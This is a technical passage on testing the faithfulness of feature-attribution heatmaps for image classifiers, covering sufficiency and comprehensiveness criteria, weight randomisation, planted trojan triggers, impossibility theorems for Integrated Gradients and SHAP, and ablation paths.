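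Even a perfect filling would leave a choice of criterion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three:

- Sufficiency is the loss of class probability when only the selected features remain. A small loss is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the loss when only the selected features are gone. A large loss is better.
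- Infidelity is the squared error made by using the attribution values to predict how the output changes when the input does. A small error is better.

Any two of these removal tests can provably rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 if it detects a head or a body, 1 if it also detects a collar, and 0 if it detects neither a head nor a body. In an image with all three, keeping only the head lowers the probability by 0.4, while keeping only the collar lowers it by 1, so the head is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the head changes nothing, because the body remains, while removing the collar lowers the probability by 0.4, so the collar is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

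The classifier is fully known here, so this disagreement is not a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithfulness" doesn't specify which comparisons matter, and that this has to be decided based on the purpose of the explanation. The retaining score of an ablation path is close to sufficiency averaged over all mask sizes, and the dissipating score is close to comprehensiveness. The contrastive score adds the two, so using it means choosing to weight them equally. Infidelity doesn't suit a path's averaged heatmap, because the heatmap's values record the order of removal rather than the size of any change in the output.

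### Randomising the weights

Some tests don't require altered images. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. Another version trains the network on images with random labels. According to Poolpol and colleagues, these tests exposed attribution methods that hardly respond to the network's weights or the labels.

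Visual comparison can be misleading, especially for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, the method gives more weight to bright pixels, so the bright parts of a photograph can stand out in the heatmap even if the gradients are pure noise.

A method can also pass the randomisation test for bad reasons. A program that generated a random heatmap seeded with the network's weights would produce a completely different heatmap whenever the weights changed. An adversarial mask would probably pass too, because it exploits quirks of one particular set of weights. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the classifier, but not a path search that responds to the wrong things in it.

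### Planting a known trigger

Researchers can also build a classifier that they know relies on a particular image feature. Casper and colleagues did this in 2023 with trojans, which are triggers, such as a small patch, that make a network give a chosen answer whenever they appear. The correct heatmap is then 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Casper and colleagues measured the average per-pixel difference between this heatmap and those of 16 attribution methods.

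Most of the methods usually came closer than an edge detector. But only occlusion consistently came closer than a blank heatmap of all zeros. The others, including Integrated Gradients, almost always did worse than the blank one.

This result shows that most of these heatmaps contain a lot of stray importance, but not that they miss the trigger, because the measure heavily penalises stray importance when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, the blank heatmap has an average error of 0.02. A heatmap with the correct value of 1 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.049, which is worse than the blank heatmap's, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once.

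Occlusion is itself a removal method, and its heatmaps matched the trigger that the experimenters had planted, so responses to partly covered images are not always artefacts. But a trigger is an easy case because it is compact and overrides everything else in the picture, while ordinary evidence for "dog" is spread over the animal and often redundant.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can be used to infer how the output changes when one feature changes within a certain range around its current value. Its main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only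 on that feature's own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem also requires at least some of the baseline values to lie outside the range. The models it covers must include ones that behave in any specified way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large neural networks can behave this way.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution can beat guessing at whether the feature raises or lowers the model's output. The rule has a lowest probability of being right among models where the feature raises the output, and another among models where the feature lowers it. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves.

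An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. For example, suppose two models each take a single feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model outputs the feature's value. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the feature increases to 0.9, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases, although increasing the feature slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The gradient distinguishes the two models, with values of 1 and −1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always gives the correct direction for small enough changes.

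The theorem is about the worst case, but errors also appeared in the average case. For a simple family of one-feature models with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. In experiments with trained networks, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to guessing on images. The image experiments used single pixels as features and varied each by up to 10 per cent of its range, so they are weak evidence about the larger regions that people look for in a heatmap.

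Integrated Gradients satisfies a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from the result. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy all the requirements.

Heatmaps from optimised mask paths satisfy neither requirement. They are not complete, because the averaged heatmap always has a mean of 0.5 and the heatmap from a boundary-straddling pair always sums to zero, regardless of how much the output differs between the photograph and the baseline.

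Linearity fails because a path ranks pixels against each other. Suppose an image has two pixels, u and v, both with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and the output is u + 2v. The best retaining path removes u first, so u gets 0.25 in the averaged heatmap and v gets 0.75. If the output is u + 0.5v instead, the path removes v first and u gets 0.75, although the u term hasn't changed.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these heatmaps, but they may not do better. An image with only one pixel has only one ablation path, and the pixel gets a score of 0.5 whether raising its value would raise or lower the output. Like Integrated Gradients heatmaps, ablation-path heatmaps are a poor guide to the effect of small changes.

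Ablation paths instead address what happens when the baseline replaces whole regions. For questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs and recording its output. Running the model on each image along a path is such a test, but the heatmap condensed from the path is not.

### What each test can detect

| Test | Fault it can detect | Main sources of error |
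|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | Top-ranked pixels have little effect on the output | Unnatural images, or a search that optimised the same score |
| ROAR | Top-ranked pixels hold little information about the class | Redundant features, negative values, mask shape, blurring |
| ROAD | Top-ranked pixels have little effect once the gaps are hard to see | Blurring, redundant features |
| Weight randomisation | The heatmap ignores what the network learned | Any dependence on the weights is enough to pass |
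| Planted trigger | The heatmap misses a known, decisive cause | The scoring rule, or evidence less compact than a trigger |

None of these studies tested ablation paths. An adversarial mask found by a path search should do well on the insertion test and would probably pass a weight-randomisation test. ROAR has a better chance of exposing it. If the top-ranked pixels are scattered specks, removing them leaves the object visible, and a newly trained classifier can still recognise it, so the mask scores poorly. However, a correct attribution can score just as poorly if the classifier has redundant evidence. Wide smoothing could hide the fault, because it turns the specks into connected patches, which tend to score better on ROAR and ROAD.
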